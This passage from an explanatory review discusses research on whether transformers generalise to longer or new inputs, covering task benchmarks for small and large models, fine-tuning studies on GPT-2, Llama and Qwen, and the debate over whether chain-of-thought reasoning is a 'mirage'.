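Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of their tasks to five large models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model had it, because the theories they were testing describe a single pass through the network. Each prompt explained the task in English, gave three solved examples of size 12, and ended with a new input of size 8 to 128. They counted a task as solved if at least one model reached 90% accuracy at size 128, after correction for guessing. They then repeated the test on GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

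The table compares these results with those of small transformers trained on each task at the same size as the test, up to size 256.

| Task | Small transformers | Large models, no reasoning | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | solved | solved | solved |
| Are at least half the bits 1? (majority) | solved | failed | solved |
| Which symbol is at a given position? (indexing) | solved | failed | solved |
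| What followed the last symbol's previous occurrence? (one-hop induction) | solved | failed | solved |
| The same look-up two or three times in a row | failed | failed | solved |
| Is the number of ones odd? (parity) | failed | failed | solved |
| Is a given edge in the graph? (edge existence) | failed | solved | solved |
| Is there a path between two nodes? | failed | failed | solved |
| Brackets up to depth 4 | solved | failed | not in every version |
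| Binary addition | failed | failed | not in every version |

Small models are a poor guide to the large ones here. Using the small models' results to predict those of large models without reasoning gives the right answer on 11 of the 17 tasks that both attempted, while predicting that the large models always fail gives the right answer on 15.

The small and large models did these tasks under different conditions, though. The small transformers had up to 65,536 training examples of each task, while the large models had a description and three examples. In the indexing task, the small models got a special token for each position and could learn what it referred to. The large models read "Query position: 8" and had to find that position without a special token. In binary addition, the small models got one token per bit, while the prompts for the large models contained unbroken strings such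 as 11110110. These differences could explain some of the large models' failures even if both kinds of model can compute the same things.

Edge existence is the one task that only the large models solved without reasoning. The input lists the edges of a graph and then asks about one of them. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and told the small models during training whether each edge was the right one, the best runs solved the task at every size but one, where the score was 87%. One configuration trained on graphs with up to 32 nodes even handled 256. The small models had failed because of how they were trained, not because a small transformer can't do the look-up. (The experiment changed two things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.)

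Reasoning made a much larger difference than model size. With the same prompts, GPT-5 failed most tasks at size 128 without reasoning and solved most of them with it. Its remaining failures are hard to interpret. The bracket task requires a model to list every legal next token after each part of the string, which at size 128 means 257 lists without a single mistake. Altabaa and colleagues think this format probably caused the failures. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of answers, depending on the format, ran out of space before they were complete. Excluding them would have raised some scores considerably but not changed which versions count as solved.

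The version of GPT-5 in these tests dates from August 2025 and GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Does pretraining remove the limits?

Training a pretrained model on the same task as a small one is a fairer way to isolate the effect of pretraining. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on ten tasks. In six of them, the model finds a symbol in a string and outputs its neighbour. If the string is "k4m7k2" and the query is "k", the right-hand neighbour is 4 for the first occurrence and 2 for the last. The six versions differ in whether the query occurs once or several times, whether the first or last occurrence counts if it repeats, and whether the model outputs the left or right neighbour. In the other four tasks, the model copies a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated symbols.

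The extended version of C-RASP has programs for six of the ten tasks, but none for finding the last occurrence or for copying strings with repeated symbols. The theory predicts that direction makes no difference. Veitsman and colleagues confirmed this pattern in small transformers trained from scratch on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150.

Researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each of ten tasks, using inputs of up to 100 symbols and randomly shifted position numbers. On inputs of 101 to 200 symbols, the model stayed perfectly accurate on all six tasks that have a program and lost accuracy on all four that do not. This is the best evidence that a finding from small transformers can hold in a much larger, pretrained model.

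The results come from a single model in the GPT-2 family and cover only runs that had learned the training data completely. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining cannot overcome the architecture's basic limits on length, but one model is not enough evidence for that. They also point out that these limits might hardly matter for a model whose training already included very long texts.

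#### What happens without fine-tuning

The results were quite different when Veitsman and colleagues instead prompted larger models with a few examples. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) on strings of 10 to 50 symbols, with 1,500 strings for each length. The models copied forwards almost perfectly even when symbols repeated, a case the theory classes as hard. They did badly at finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, which the theory classes as easy. Every model was also better at finding the neighbour on the right than the one on the left, and at copying forwards than backwards.

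These results don't contradict the theory, because it concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 symbols is short for these models. They show that pretraining produces its own strengths and weaknesses. The models probably do better in one direction because predicting the next word constantly trains them to find what came after something. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the attention paths that do this, forward copying got worse but backward copying did not. Disabling the paths that look for what came before had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning GPT-2 largely removed the difference between directions.

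To see whether the limits on copying matter in longer texts, Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to repeat paragraphs of about 500 tokens. The models copied passages from research papers published in April 2025 without a single mistake, but they made errors on paragraphs of shuffled pseudo-Latin. Nearly all of these errors began at a token that had different continuations elsewhere in the same paragraph, as the theory predicts. Such tokens made up about 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph, but they probably filled a larger share of its positions because each has to occur at least twice, so the link between these tokens and the errors is somewhat weaker than it looks. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often copying fails, because it was designed to study the kind of mistake rather than its frequency.

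### Is written-out reasoning a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew a much bolder conclusion about large models from small ones. (This is a different Zhao from the study of 200 runs per model size.) They trained transformers to apply operations to four-letter strings. One operation, F1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another, F2, rotates the string by one place. The model reads a string and two operations, writes the result of the first operation, and then gives the final answer. The main model has four layers and about 68,000 parameters.

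The model got every answer right on pairs of operations from its training data, but at most 1% right when it had to apply F1 twice without having trained on that pair. In one example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, then rotated the letters as if the second operation were F2. Models trained on four-letter strings also got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and small changes to the format of the question caused many errors.

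Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage", meaning that it reproduces patterns from the training data and disappears outside them. They write that this also holds for large pretrained models.

#### What the small models could have learned

The experiment supports this only weakly, mainly for reasons other than model size. If every training example has F1 followed by F2, a model can ignore the operation symbols and still get every example right. In a milder version, training included three of the four possible pairs of two operations, and the test applied one of the operations twice. But in training that operation had only appeared with the other one, so the data still fitted the rule "after this operation, do the other one". Two operations are also very few, given how much Moisio and colleagues gained by adding more kinds of phrase. The training strings were also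 all the same length, which is a poor basis for any claim about length.

Some right answers were equally uninformative because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. A model trained on one order could get the other right while writing down the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues noticed this and added a third operation for which order matters. Models trained on one order then scored zero on the other, as expected if they had learned a fixed sequence.

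The paper also proves that the error on new data is at most the training error, plus a term that grows with the difference between training and test data, plus a term for sampling. The proof uses nothing about chain of thought or transformers and would hold for any model whose error has a maximum. More importantly, this upper limit allows the error to rise when the data change but does not require it to. When the test inputs have zero probability in training, the limit is twice the largest possible error, which no model could exceed anyway.

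#### The criticism, and larger models

The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes three objections to the paper. The first is that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because there is only one way to proceed and the model never has to detect a mistake and try something else. The second is that the model is far too small, since useful reasoning appeared only in much larger ones. The third is that the paper compares the models with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also rely on familiar patterns and do worse outside their field.

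The first objection is right about the word "reasoning", but a system that cannot recombine two steps it knows would also have a serious problem with reasoning. The third objection is fair, but a comparison with people would have to give them the same information as the model. Anyone who was told what F1 does could apply it twice, but someone who had only seen examples of F1 followed by F2 might not be able to separate the two operations.

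The current version of the paper at least partly answers the second objection. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, which fail in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter task, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion.

| Test after fine-tuning | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|
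| Familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New pairs of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar questions with 5% noise | 32.3% | 10.0% |

This shows that more parameters do not help when the training data are equally narrow, but it leaves the broader claim open. Fine-tuning took 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about three million examples including repeats, all in the same format. That much training can teach a model to produce one pattern regardless of what it could do before. One could test what pretraining contributes by explaining F1 and F2 to the original models in the prompt, letting them reason, and asking for a new pair. GPT-5's results on repeated look-ups suggest that a large model might do well on such a test.

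Zhao and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training on the new operations quickly fixed the failures. They see this as widening the range of tasks familiar to the models, rather than improving their reasoning. The further training also serves as a rough target-trained control, showing that the new operations were not too hard for the models.

In VentureBeat's *LLMs generate fluent nonsense when reasoning outside their training zone*, Zhao gives companies the more modest advice that chain of thought is useful on familiar tasks and needs careful checking where mistakes would have serious consequences. The experiments are enough to justify this advice.

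### Undisclosed training data

With a large model, nobody outside the laboratory that trained it can check whether a structure was absent from the training data. OpenAI, for example, has not published what GPT-5 was trained on. Zhao and colleagues accept that this limits how precisely they can test their account on commercial models.

Three methods make it very unlikely that a model has seen the exact test item. Altabaa and colleagues generated random inputs, Veitsman and colleagues used texts that were newer than the models, and Zhao and colleagues invented operation symbols that meant nothing to the models before fine-tuning. However, none of these methods makes the structure new. For example, a paragraph from a paper published last week contains new sentences, but their structure is familiar, and so is the task of copying them.

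Even if the training data were published, it would be hard to confirm that a structure is absent from it. Searching for a particular sentence is easy, but finding every sentence with a certain structure means analysing the grammar of the entire collection. The model may also have learned the same structure from another language or from program code. In a collection that large, few structures that people use will be completely absent. Most tests of large models are therefore density shifts at best, in which the structure is rare in the training data but not absent.

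The same uncertainty affects claims of failure. When a large model gets an unusual sentence wrong, the sentence's structure may have been missing from the training data, or it may have occurred there thousands of times. Large models also fail at majority, the task of deciding which of two symbols is more common, when they answer without reasoning. Their training data probably included many such comparisons, so these failures show a weakness that has little to do with novelty.

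### A small model's failure is not a ceiling

A small model's failure on a task can be weak evidence about what a large system can do. Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers could not learn parity even for strings of eight bits, but GPT-5 with reasoning solved it for strings of 128 bits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of that length, so GPT-5 cannot have memorised the answers.

Size may not be the main reason. The small models that failed had to produce the answer in a single pass, which is much harder than working through the string bit by bit. GPT-5 also fails on parity at this length when it has to answer directly, while Kraus and colleagues' 25-million-parameter transformers succeeded at twice their training length once they wrote out suitable steps.

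GPT-5's success does not show that it has learned a parity rule that holds at every length. The test used 128 strings at each length, up to 128 bits, and a model could get six of the 128 wrong and still pass. The task was also not structurally new to GPT-5, because the prompt defined parity and many textbooks describe the standard method, which is to read from left to right while keeping track of odd or even. Reliably carrying out a known method on long inputs is useful, but it differs from handling an arrangement that was absent from training.

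Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that writing out reasoning improves a model's accuracy, but the text does not necessarily describe accurately what happens inside the model. A correct list of intermediate parities is therefore good evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence about how the model would handle a string ten times as long.
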